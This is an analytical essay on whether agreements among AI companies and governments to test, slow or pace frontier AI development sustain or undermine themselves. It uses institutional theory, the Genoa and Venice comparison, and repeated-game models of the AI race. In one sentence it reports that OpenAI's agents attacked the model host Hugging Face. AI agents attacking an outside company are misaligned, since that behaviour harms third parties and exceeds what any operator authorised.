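# Whether Cooperation on AI Sustains or Undermines Itself

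## What it means for cooperation to sustain or undermine itself

AI companies and governments have made many agreements with one another about how to build, test and use artificial intelligence. Some commit the parties only to publish information or keep talking. Others would have a company or country hold back a system that it could profitably build or release. Whether such an agreement lasts depends partly on events that none of its members control, such as an election or a technical breakthrough. It also depends on how the agreement changes its members, including which of them get richer, which catch up with the others, and which learn to trust each other. These changes can give members more reason to stay, or weaken their reasons so slowly that nobody notices until late.

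*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of four rival developers (Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Within days, critics doubted that anything would come of it. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the necessary coordination "highly unrealistic". Connor Martin, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, said that the stock market puts pressure on the companies not to slow down, however sincere they are.

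### Cooperation and harmony

In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane use "cooperation" only for parties whose interests partly conflict. Such parties cooperate when they adjust their actions to one another's actual or expected preferences, usually with each giving something up. Keohane's *After Hegemony* distinguishes cooperation from discord and from harmony, in which each party helps the others just by pursuing its own interest. Two AI companies that protect their models from theft because each would otherwise lose money are in harmony and need no agreement. If they delay a release until outside testers have finished, they are cooperating, provided each would rather have released on time.

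The slowdown of 2026 is a case of mixed interests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry that increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but in which no company could slow down alone without losing too much ground to its rivals. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. If every chief executive had come to prefer a slower pace regardless of what rivals did, their interests would have been in harmony and promises to slow down would have been unnecessary. Because their interests are mixed, each party faces a temptation, which is what it would gain by defecting (breaking the agreement, openly or in secret) while the others still cooperate.

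None of this makes cooperation good. A price-fixing cartel cooperates too.

A dominant power often helps to create an international regime, which is the set of rules, norms and bodies through which states govern one issue together. Keohane argued that the regime need not decay at the same pace as that power declines. So the conditions that create an agreement can differ from those that sustain it.

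### How an agreement changes its own footing

Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. In its standard account, an agreement can hold without an authority to enforce it if every party prefers to keep it as long as the others do. Such an agreement is called self-enforcing. This account has trouble explaining why institutions seem to decay from within, because if nobody has a reason to act differently, any change has to come from outside.

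The economist Avner Greif and the political scientist David Laitin proposed a solution in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (2004). They start from conditions that game theorists normally treat as fixed: the parties' wealth, number, patience and loyalties. Some of these, which they call quasi-parameters, are fixed only in the short run. The institution itself changes them a little each year, but such small changes do not alter anyone's behaviour.

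Greif and Laitin give three reasons why people would not react when conditions change. People rarely know all the relevant conditions, so they take the established rule, and the fact that others follow it, as their best guide. Attention is scarce, and few people reconsider their habits. Even someone who notices the change has to guess what everyone else will do, which usually makes carrying on as before the safest choice.

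Let *q* stand for the slow-moving conditions, *x* for the current outside circumstances, and *S(q)* for the set of circumstances in which every party would still keep the agreement. The agreement holds until *x* first falls outside *S(q)*. Cooperating this year changes *q*, and so changes *S(q)*. The agreement is self-sustaining (Greif and Laitin write "self-reinforcing") if the set grows and self-undermining if it shrinks.

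An agreement can therefore be self-enforcing and self-undermining at once. Compliance may look perfect for years while the set of circumstances in which the agreement is self-enforcing shrinks. The end then looks sudden, because a crisis reveals a change that had been under way for a long time. But the set could shrink by less each year and settle at a size that still includes the circumstances the parties actually face, so Greif and Laitin's claim that an institution which constantly undermines itself must eventually fail is too strong as it stands. For an agreement that has to last only a few years, the speed of the shrinkage matters as much as its direction.

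An arrangement can also sustain itself without being beneficial. In Greif and Laitin's example, public pensions help people live longer and give them less reason to have children. As the population ages, the scheme pays each member less, but political support for it rises because more voters are old.

### Genoa and Venice

Their main historical evidence is a comparison of two Italian trading cities. Powerful clans in both cities agreed to share a government because joint action overseas was profitable, and both agreements worked at first.

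Genoa's clans governed from 1096 through elected consuls, and mutual deterrence kept the peace. Each main clan expected the others to seize the city if they could, and each stayed strong enough to prevent that. Cooperation made Genoa rich, which made the city more worth seizing, so the clans armed. They bought land and fortified it, built networks of clients, and raised their members to avenge any insult to the clan.

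For a while an outside danger hid the effect. From 1154 the Emperor Frederick Barbarossa tried to regain control of northern Italy, and the clans held together against him and expanded their trade. In 1164 civil wars in Germany drew him away. Genoa again faced no serious threat from abroad, as before 1154. It had been at peace then, but this time it fell into a long civil war, whose worst years were 1189 to 1194. This is the best evidence in the whole comparison that something inside the city had changed, because the outside circumstances were roughly the same in both periods.

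In 1194 a later emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, pressed the clans to repair their cooperation. They hired a *podestà*, an outsider who governed for one year with his own soldiers and judges and would side against any clan that attacked. His threat was credible because the city paid him at the end of his term, and a clan that had seized power would have had no reason to pay him. Peace and growth returned. But the new arrangement still rested on a balance of armed clans, so every clan kept arming. Families merged into larger blocs under a common surname, and by the fifteenth century about thirty of these dominated the city. The commoners, enriched by the same trade but shut out of office, formed their own faction, and eventually no *podestà* could maintain the balance.

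After centuries of fighting over the office of Doge, the city's ruler, Venice's clans agreed to unite against any clan that tried to take the city by force. Their political procedures gave each clan a reason to keep this agreement. From 1032 councils limited the Doge's authority, and after 1172 he could not act against their advice. The Venetians chose each new Doge by drawing thirty nobles by lot from the Great Council, then holding nine more rounds of lots and delegation, with no more than one member of a family on any committee. There were many offices with short terms, and all the important clans shared the profits of empire, whether or not they belonged to a winning alliance. A clan therefore gained little by fortifying its house or recruiting clients. Over time the clans weakened, and the agreement could survive in a wider range of circumstances.

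Two cities are limited evidence for a theory. Greif and Laitin acknowledge that Venice probably began with wealth and arms more evenly spread, and with a run of able leaders. They also trace the boom in both cities partly to the decline of Muslim and Byzantine sea power, so control of Genoa might have become more valuable under almost any government. But Venice had much the same boom and its clans did not arm in response, which suggests that the boom alone does not explain why Genoa's did. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, complicate the account of Venice's success. They credit the reforms of 1032 and 1172 to a broad class of merchants whom trade had enriched, but find that from 1297 a small group of very wealthy merchants blocked competition, so Venice's order lasted but increasingly served insiders.

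### Three histories that look alike

Suppose a member leaves an AI agreement three years after it began. As far as an outsider can tell, at least three different histories could have led to the departure.

The cooperation may have eroded itself, as in Genoa. One test is whether the agreement, as it stood on its first day, would have survived the circumstances of its last day. If so, something weakened it in between. The cooperation eroded itself only if that weakening was an effect of cooperating. Falling computing costs, for instance, could weaken a pact by bringing in new competitors, but those competitors could have arrived even if the pact had never existed.

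An agreement may also have ended because of an outside shock, such as a war or a hostile new government, that would have broken it even on its first day. Often a shock and earlier weakening both contribute. The emperor's departure in 1164 was a shock, but years of arming had made Genoa fragile enough for it to matter.

The remaining possibility is that the agreement never changed what anyone did. If the parties would have acted the same way without signing it, there was no cooperation to erode, and a party's exit is not evidence about whether cooperation can last. The agreement's survival would not have been much evidence either, since a promise that requires no change in behavior is easy to keep. At a government summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies pledged to assess the risks of their models and possibly to halt some of them, and ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised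 to halt AI development* immediately asked whether they would keep the pledge. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had a similar worry about the plans of September 2026, telling Huamani and Chan that independent auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish their measures.

### Companies and governments

Cooperation on AI takes place at two levels, among frontier developers (companies able to train models at or near the highest current capability) and among governments. Each level depends on the other, so a judgement about one alone will often be wrong.

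The companies need governments because they cannot easily get assurance about their rivals, or legal permission to cooperate, on their own. Fortune (2026) reported that they want neutral, government-backed checks that hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They need legal permission because competition law restricts what rivals may agree. The three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reflects these needs. First, Anthropic, the company Dario Amodei heads, acts alone by admitting outside evaluators. Companies in democracies then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to the second step because he did not want a few commercially aligned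 firms writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

What governments do also limits what companies can do. Amodei's essay calls for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances without necessarily stopping it. In his account, American companies can pace only up to the size of their lead over Chinese ones, meaning the time the Chinese companies would need to reach the Americans' present capability. If the Chinese companies do not slow down, each month of progress the American companies forgo takes about a month off that lead. On Amodei's premises, the lead therefore behaves like a quasi-parameter, since a pact among American companies depends partly on the lead and also uses it up, unless their governments bring China in or find another way to preserve the gap.

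Governments depend on companies in turn. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) argue that cross-border rules are needed partly because multinational firms develop the technology and can work under several legal systems at once. They add that a state with laxer rules may gain a competitive edge, which tempts others to loosen theirs. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) observed that corporate leaders had seats at governments' own summits that summer. At the June 2026 G7 summit, AI executives offered to work out common standards. A Brookings commentary urged G7 leaders to accept, provided that government and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable.

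The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) complained that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

### What the parties agree to do

AI agreements cover four main kinds of conduct, and they differ a good deal in what they cost.

Sharing information is usually the least demanding form of cooperation. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes OpenAI's list of measures for a national framework, which includes clear rules for reporting incidents and shared ways to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

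Common testing goes further because it gives outsiders access to a company's internal work. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models.

Limits on use forbid particular applications, such as help with biological weapons, while limits on pace restrict development itself and affect what the companies compete over.

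Amodei ranks the options for agreements between rival governments by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses is the most feasible, followed by testing before release, a "speed limit" on self-improving systems, and pacing the whole field, which is the hardest. He argues that the speed limit is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because going from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage. That holds only if the other side slows too and each can see that the other has. The kinds of cooperation are therefore not really separate options, because a limit on pace needs shared information and testing, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was presenting proposals for legislation alongside voluntary steps by Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On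 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five principles, which run from risk assessment through testing and embedded evaluators to a speed limit and pacing.

An agreement's legal form is separate from its content. Tallberg and colleagues classify arrangements by whether they are hard law, such as treaties, or soft law, such as declarations and codes of conduct, and by whether one central institution runs them. Neither classification shows whether an arrangement changes how its members behave.

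### The questions in order

Anyone judging a particular agreement has to answer the questions in order, because if the answer to either of the first two is no, there is no working cooperation whose future is worth predicting.

1. Do the parties act differently because of the agreement?
2. Would each of them keep it today, given what it could gain by defecting and how soon the others would find out and respond?
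3. Which slow-moving conditions does cooperating change, and does each change widen or narrow the range of circumstances in which the parties would stay?
4. What happened to earlier regimes that rested on similar conditions?
5. How does the small number of frontier developers alter the answers?
6. How will the public react as companies and governments put AI to use, and could a backlash (organised opposition to the way they have developed or used it) push the parties together or drive them apart?

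## Checking whether each party would keep the agreement today

Suppose two frontier developers agree to hold back their strongest models until outside testers have evaluated them. Whether the agreement is self-enforcing depends on what each company would gain by breaking it and how the other would respond. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard tool for working this out.

### Two companies, round after round

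In each period, say six months, each company either holds back or races. Its payoff depends on both companies' choices. The first number in each cell is the first company's payoff.

| | Second holds back | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **First races** | 5, −2 | 1, 1 |

In game theorists' notation, these payoffs are *T* = 5 for racing alone, *R* = 3 when both hold back, *P* = 1 when both race, and *S* = −2 for holding back while the other races. (This *S* is unrelated to the set *S(q)* in the previous section.) The units are arbitrary.

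If the companies met only once, both would race. A company that races gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of −2 if the other races. Each would therefore end up with 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

Repetition helps because each company can respond to what the other did. Suppose both follow a grim trigger, where each holds back until the other races, then races forever. Two more quantities now matter. The discount factor, *d*, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next period is worth relative to the same payoff now, taking into account the chance that there is no next period. The detection lag, *L*, is the number of periods a defection goes unanswered.

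A company that keeps the agreement gets *R* in every period, which is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A company that defects gets *T* for *L* periods and *P* ever after, which is worth

T(1 − d^L) / (1 − d) + d^L P / (1 − d).

Setting the first amount at least as large as the second and rearranging gives the condition for cooperation:

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is what a defector gains per period while nobody responds, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once the other company starts to race. Here the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5, so *d* must be at least 0.50 if the response comes after one period, 0.71 after two and 0.84 after four. If *d* is exactly 0.50 and the response comes after one period, keeping the agreement and breaking it are both worth 6.

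A similar result holds in a richer model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms vary their speed continuously and add a risk of disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. Each firm sees the other's internal progress only after a delay. At low risk, the firms cannot sustain pacing however short the delay, and at high risk they can sustain it however long the delay. At intermediate risk, they can sustain it only if the delay is below a maximum.

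### When the contest can end for good

Many people in AI expect the race to reach a finish after which the loser can never catch up. If *h* is the chance that the race finishes in a given period, and *b* is the company's ordinary patience, then *d* = *b*(1 − *h*).

If *b* is 0.95, which corresponds to discounting by about 10 percent a year, then *d* is 0.76 when *h* is 0.2 and 0.67 when *h* is 0.3. With a lag of two periods, the agreement needs *d* to be at least 0.71, so it holds when *h* is 0.2 and fails when *h* is 0.3, even though the yearly payoffs and the monitoring are the same.

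| Detection lag | Smallest *d* that sustains cooperation | Largest *h* it can bear, if *b* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2 periods | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 4 periods | 0.84 | 0.11 |

This probably understates the damage, because it treats the finish only as the end of the payoffs. There is also a prize for finishing first, and a company is more likely to win it by racing alone. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) measures this gain as the gap between first and second prize, multiplied by how much racing alone improves the odds of coming first. Suppose the gap is 20 and the odds rise from 50 to 75 percent. Racing alone is then worth an extra 5 if the finish comes that period, and with *h* at 0.2 that adds 1 to *T*. The fraction becomes 3/5, and a lag of two now requires *d* of 0.77, so the agreement that just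 survived at 0.76 fails.

In the version of their model where countries choose once and stick to it, Abraham and colleagues weigh the prize against the ordinary returns that countries earn along the way. The prize's weight is proportional to the odds that artificial general intelligence (AGI, which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks) arrives in the next round. This weight is 1/19 at a 5 percent chance of arrival and 1 at a 50 percent chance, so a country that raises its forecast from 5 to 50 percent gives the prize nineteen times as much weight.

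Cooperation is even harder to sustain when everyone knows when the race will end. In the last period there is no future cooperation to protect, so both sides race. Knowing this, neither has a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same logic applies to every earlier period, back to the present. Uncertainty about the end date prevents this, so a confident, shared forecast of the year someone will win could do a lot of harm.

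The finish of the AI race may not be near and decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024, in a passage quoted in the 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, that a country months behind on AGI might be left behind permanently, which would make any arms control at that stage extremely unstable. But in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon contends that AGI would not give a state a reliable way to disarm a nuclear rival in a first strike. If so, the loser of the race could still deter an invasion. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 role-playing games about the AI race and found that teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. This is only weak evidence against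 assuming a single winner, because the rules of a game partly determine who gets there when.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower cheats from the start and the leader never responds, the follower overtakes the leader during the pause. But the leader restarts when the pause ends and still reaches the top level of capability first, in month 39.6. In this example, cheating is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then.

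The agreement's survival, however, depends on what the parties believe. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that leaders who expect a decisive breakthrough will act on that expectation even if it is mistaken.

### When each side would rather hold back

Racing could also cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, including the racer, and this risk reduces the racer's gain of 2 from defecting. Suppose both companies have an expected loss of *c* in each period when either one races. Then *T* falls to 5 − *c*, while *R* stays at 3. *P* also falls by *c*, so the gap between *T* and *P* is still 4, and the fraction in the condition shrinks to (2 − *c*)/4. If *c* is 1, a lag of two periods requires a *d* of only 0.50, and a 30 percent chance of a finish no longer breaks the agreement.

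Once *c* exceeds 2, racing alone is worth less than joint restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, while any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. In a stag hunt, cooperation requires no patience, but each company prefers restraint only if it is confident enough that the other will hold back too. At *c* = 3, a company should hold back only if it is at least 75 percent sure that the other will. At *c* = 4, 60 percent is enough.

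Several authors think the prisoner's dilemma is already the wrong model of the AI race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, then the race also carries severe risks of war and loss of control. They conclude that the race is a problem of trust. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also reject the prisoner's dilemma model.

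In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a party that races alone has a chance *p* of losing control of the AI, with a loss of *D*, and otherwise gets a win worth *W*. Joint restraint is worth zero, so racing alone is worse than restraint once *p* exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 percent if the loss is as large as the win, 10 percent if it is 9 times as large, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as large. One commenter objected that the people in charge may set *W* very high, since a superintelligence might save them from aging and death.

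That calculation does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, because the post assumes that if both sides hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and so nobody loses. Abraham and colleagues assume that someone will build AGI whatever happens, and that restraint only makes it safer, so a party that holds back can still come second. In their model, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma only when the shared cost of a reckless arrival exceeds the gain from racing alone (5 in the example above). The proposals of 2026 were mostly for pacing, which slows the race but still leaves a winner. Abraham and colleagues' assumption therefore fits those proposals better, and the post's low thresholds are probably too optimistic for them.

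*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the size of the winner's advantage. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race toward superintelligence, and a racer that wins has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The paper's formulas imply that, if the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, a state would match its rival's pause if it thought catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It would pause alone only if it thought catastrophe at least 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, the game is a stag hunt. If the loser kept 30 percent of the benefit, the thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

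The 15 percent figure is rough. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, but those results don't determine an average. They also use open letters, polls and new government institutes to infer that fear is rising, but these are indirect evidence of what leaders would give up.

Leaders' statements offer some evidence of whether they would keep an agreement, but it is easy to read too much into them. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Taken at face value, that answer fits a stag hunt, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if rivals had stopped. Amodei said he would prefer a mutual pause,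 but players in both games would prefer that. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury secretary said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Someone who expects the other side to race will race in either game, so this remark is evidence of a belief about China but very little evidence of American preferences.

The parties might instead be in deadlock, where both prefer a joint race to joint restraint and so have nothing to agree on. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such payoffs in each round, giving each player 2 when both develop unsafely and 1 when both develop safely. But risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each in total, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so joint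 safety is better once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent. A company that looks only at the next quarter could therefore sincerely see deadlock when the payoffs over the whole race make it a dilemma.

### Where the calculation can mislead

The grim trigger assumes that a defector loses its advantage as soon as the other side responds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let the defector keep the lead it built up in secret. If that lead is worth 1 extra in every later period, the defector gets 2 instead of 1 after detection, and with a lag of two the required *d* rises from 0.71 to 0.82. If the lead brings the defector's later payoff to 3 or more, no amount of patience will sustain the agreement, and a patient company has even more reason to cheat. Gan cites a similar result by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in which fully informed parties fight because an advantage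 won today keeps bringing benefits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, patience favors pacing because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers that come late in a race, so whether patience helps depends on whether the lead or the danger lasts longer.

Misread signals also threaten the agreement, because under a grim trigger one false alarm ends cooperation for good. If each period has a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm, the agreement lasts ten periods on average, or five years here. Expecting false alarms also weakens the agreement from the start. With a lag of one and a chance *e* of a false alarm, the condition becomes *d*(1 − *e*) ≥ 0.5, so false alarms have the same effect as a higher chance that the contest ends.

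Forgiving a defector after a while is the obvious remedy, but it weakens the deterrent against cheating. With a lag of one, racing for only two periods deters a defector if *d* is at least 0.62, compared with 0.50 for racing forever. Racing for one period never deters a defector, who gains 2 now and loses 2 later.

The parties may doubt that a defection would be punished. After a defection, both companies would earn more by returning to cooperation than by racing forever, and a defector who expects a quick reconciliation has less to fear. Fear of catastrophe can also undermine the threat. A company that catches its rival racing will race in response only if *P* is better than *S*. In the example, *P* is higher by 3, so if a second racer would add more than 3 to the expected loss, the betrayed company does better not to race. Gan works through the same choice for a country that discovers a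 secret advance. Restarting recovers strategic value worth 1.2 and adds 0.8 in spending and risk, so the threat is credible by a small margin.

Even when all the conditions hold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Repeated games usually have many equilibria (outcomes in which no party gains by changing course alone), and two companies that each expect the other to race will both race, whatever *d* is. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in Gan's model and at moderate risk in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. *Racing to Ruin* examines what determines the outcome when each firm would stop if its rival did, but suspects that the rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because a firm that will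 soon learn whether its rival has stopped would rather wait than stop first.

People behave much as these models suggest they would. In the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, players did reach agreements to slow down, but deception was common even then, and trust was hard to establish. The games show that people playing these roles readily defect in secret, though none of them had a real company or country at stake.

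### Estimating the quantities

Anyone judging a real agreement has to put something in place of the invented numbers.

| Quantity | Where to look | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Order of *T*, *R*, *P*, *S* | What parties say they would do if rivals stopped; what they do when a rival delays | Moderate: words are cheap, and actions are few |
| Sizes of the payoffs | Revenue, market value and military plans that depend on being first | Poor for companies, a guess for governments |
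| Ordinary patience, *b* | Cost of capital; time to the next funding round or election | Fair |
| Chance of a decisive finish, *h* | Leaders' own forecasts and investments | A guess |
| Detection lag, *L* | Gap between a model's internal use and its release; access for inspectors; time needed to restart | The best of them, though secrecy hides the worst cases |
| Trust in the other side | Official statements; past compliance | Poor |

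The order of the payoffs is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. How patient the parties must be to keep cooperating depends on the sizes of the payoffs, which are much harder to know. Gan says there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much countries value survival and strategic control, and does not try to calibrate these values.

The detection lag deserves the most effort, since outsiders can observe parts of it and the parties can shorten it. It includes the time needed to respond. In Gan's calibration, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has just paused, so a leader that discovers a secret advance after ten months has two months to restart. That margin narrows as the pause goes on. Detection doesn't have to be certain. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make it unprofitable, though a government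 that went ahead anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

Because *h* is a guess, it is better to calculate how high it can be before a party would leave. With six-month periods and the payoffs used here, an agreement with a one-year lag holds as long as each party puts the chance of a decisive finish below about 45 percent a year. With a six-month lag, the limit is about 72 percent. A judge then only has to decide whether each party's belief is above or below the limit. But the limit also depends on the payoffs. For the one-year lag, it falls to 22 percent a year if the fraction (T − R)/(T − P) is 0.7 instead of 0.5, and rises to 67 percent if the fraction is 0.3. If a party's belief probably lies between those two limits, the calculation cannot determine whether it would stay.

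The calculation also has to be done separately for each party, because a leader and a follower face different choices. Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a state with an 88 percent chance of winning an even race would match its rival's pause however mild the feared catastrophe. The trailing state would match a pause only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Whether an agreement between them holds therefore depends on the follower's reasons for staying. These models also represent each state as one decision-maker with one time horizon, whereas an American administration faces an election every four years and may give up a long-term gain to win one.

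## Tracing how cooperation changes the reasons to cooperate

The two companies in the previous section faced the same payoffs in every period, but real companies' payoffs change over time. A year of holding back changes how far ahead each company is, how well each can watch the other, and how much it costs to comply. Economists study such cases with dynamic games, in which today's choices alter tomorrow's payoffs. For example, Bård Harstad analyzes climate agreements with a game in which countries both emit greenhouse gases and invest in green technology, so each period starts with the gases and technology that have already built up.

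To trace a feedback in an AI agreement, start with something the parties do because of the agreement, and follow its effects until they reach one of the quantities in the condition for cooperation:

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

A higher payoff from racing alone (*T*) or a longer detection lag (*L*) makes the condition harder to meet. A higher payoff from joint restraint (*R*) or a higher discount factor (*d*) makes it easier.

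### Feedbacks that strengthen an agreement

Monitoring tends to improve with practice. Outside evaluators new to a company do not know what its ordinary training runs look like, so the company could hide a good deal from them. After a year they should be better at telling a routine jump in computing use from a suspicious one. This shortens the lag in detecting violations and reduces false alarms.

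In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major AI data centers are and how capable their internal systems have become, partly to prepare for stricter verification later. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START arms-reduction treaties despite deep distrust, so states can accept inspection before they trust each other. But evaders also learn how to get around monitoring, and states that suspect a rival of doing this with its chips may demand to see everything that runs on them. As a last resort, they may want the chips switched off, which would lose the economic benefits of AI that is already safe to use.

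Compliance also gives some people a stake in the rules. A company that has hired testers and secured its laboratories has already paid much of the cost, and scrapping the rules would mostly help competitors that had not. The company therefore has a reason to defend the rules and push to extend them to everyone else. Officials whose budgets depend on the rules have the same incentive. *From Gridlock to Ratchet* (Rowan, 2025) describes a similar split in climate politics. Coal and oil companies oppose climate policy however governments design it, but steel and chemical makers mainly fear foreign competitors with laxer rules, and may drop their opposition once those competitors face the same costs.

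AI companies' voluntary commitments show little sign of this effect so far. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a Future of Life Institute report that found the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. One reason may be that a company can rewrite a voluntary commitment on its own. Such a commitment never bound the company's rivals, so defending it does not stop them from undercutting the company.

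### When each new member makes joining easier

Practice can make compliance easier, and each new member can make joining more attractive to the next. *Catalytic Cooperation* (Hale, 2020) presents a theory of climate politics based on effects like these. Hale argues that the problem has three important features missing from the usual theory, which treats emissions cuts as a public good that every country would rather leave to others. Cutting emissions often produces joint goods, meaning private benefits such as cleaner air alongside the public one. Preferences also differ, so some countries, cities and companies want to act whatever the rest do. Finally, action has increasing returns, because early action lowers the cost of later action. Under these conditions, the main obstacle is getting anyone to start, and free riding matters less.

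In an article for Good Authority, Hale gives the example of renewable energy, where early investment by California and Germany lowered prices enough for renewables to compete with fossil fuels in many uses. This changed the costs and benefits for everyone else. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change follows the same logic. It lets each country choose its own target, asks for a new one every five years, and uses reviews to help governments learn. Cooperation under the agreement continued after President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave. Hale acknowledges that the agreement has no way to coerce laggards, and expects industries that depend on fossil fuels to fight harder as climate policy begins to threaten their existence.

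Some participants still have to cooperate first. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2012) uses the term "tipping set" for a group whose members, by switching together, can induce everyone else to switch. Suppose five companies could join a testing scheme. Joining costs each company 2.5, and each member gains 1 for every other member. No company will join alone. But if three join together, a fourth will join because it gains 3, and the fifth will then join because it gains 4. Each of the five is now 1.5 better off and has no reason to leave. But the first three each lose 0.5 until the others join, so they might hesitate.

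The evidence from climate policy is encouraging but indirect. Rowan compared the targets that 112 countries set under the Paris Agreement in 2015 with the ones they set for the Glasgow summit in 2021. Seventy-three countries strengthened their targets, nine kept them and thirty weakened them. Countries strengthened their targets more if they shared many memberships in international organizations with states that had set strong targets in 2015. Melnick (2025) also finds that countries' climate efforts rise together, and suggests that governments learn from each other's results whether green policy is worthwhile. But cheaper technology could have led many countries to do more without any of them influencing the others, and countries that strengthen their targets may not cut their emissions.

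For AI, the theory fits testing better than pacing. A company that tests thoroughly gets a more reliable product, and the second company to adopt a set of tests should pay less than the first did. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's head of AI policy, said with some scorn in September 2026 that trading some performance for reliability and predictability was simply good business, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026).

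Slowing down brings fewer private benefits, and each company that slows down may make racing alone more rewarding for the others. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the private benefits are larger than they look. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay.

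OpenAI's pause in August 2026 did not quickly lead Anthropic, its main rival, to follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped some model work days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to carry on. Less than four weeks later, Amodei called for pacing, but he did not give OpenAI's restraint as a reason. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

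### Feedbacks that weaken an agreement

When the leading company holds back, rivals outside the agreement catch up. A company that is far ahead gains little by breaking the agreement, because it would probably finish first anyway. If its lead shrinks to a few weeks, a sprint could decide whether it wins. Restraint by the leader therefore raises *T*. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes a similar effect in a close race between countries, where companies feel more pressure to release models without careful safety work and governments become reluctant to require it.

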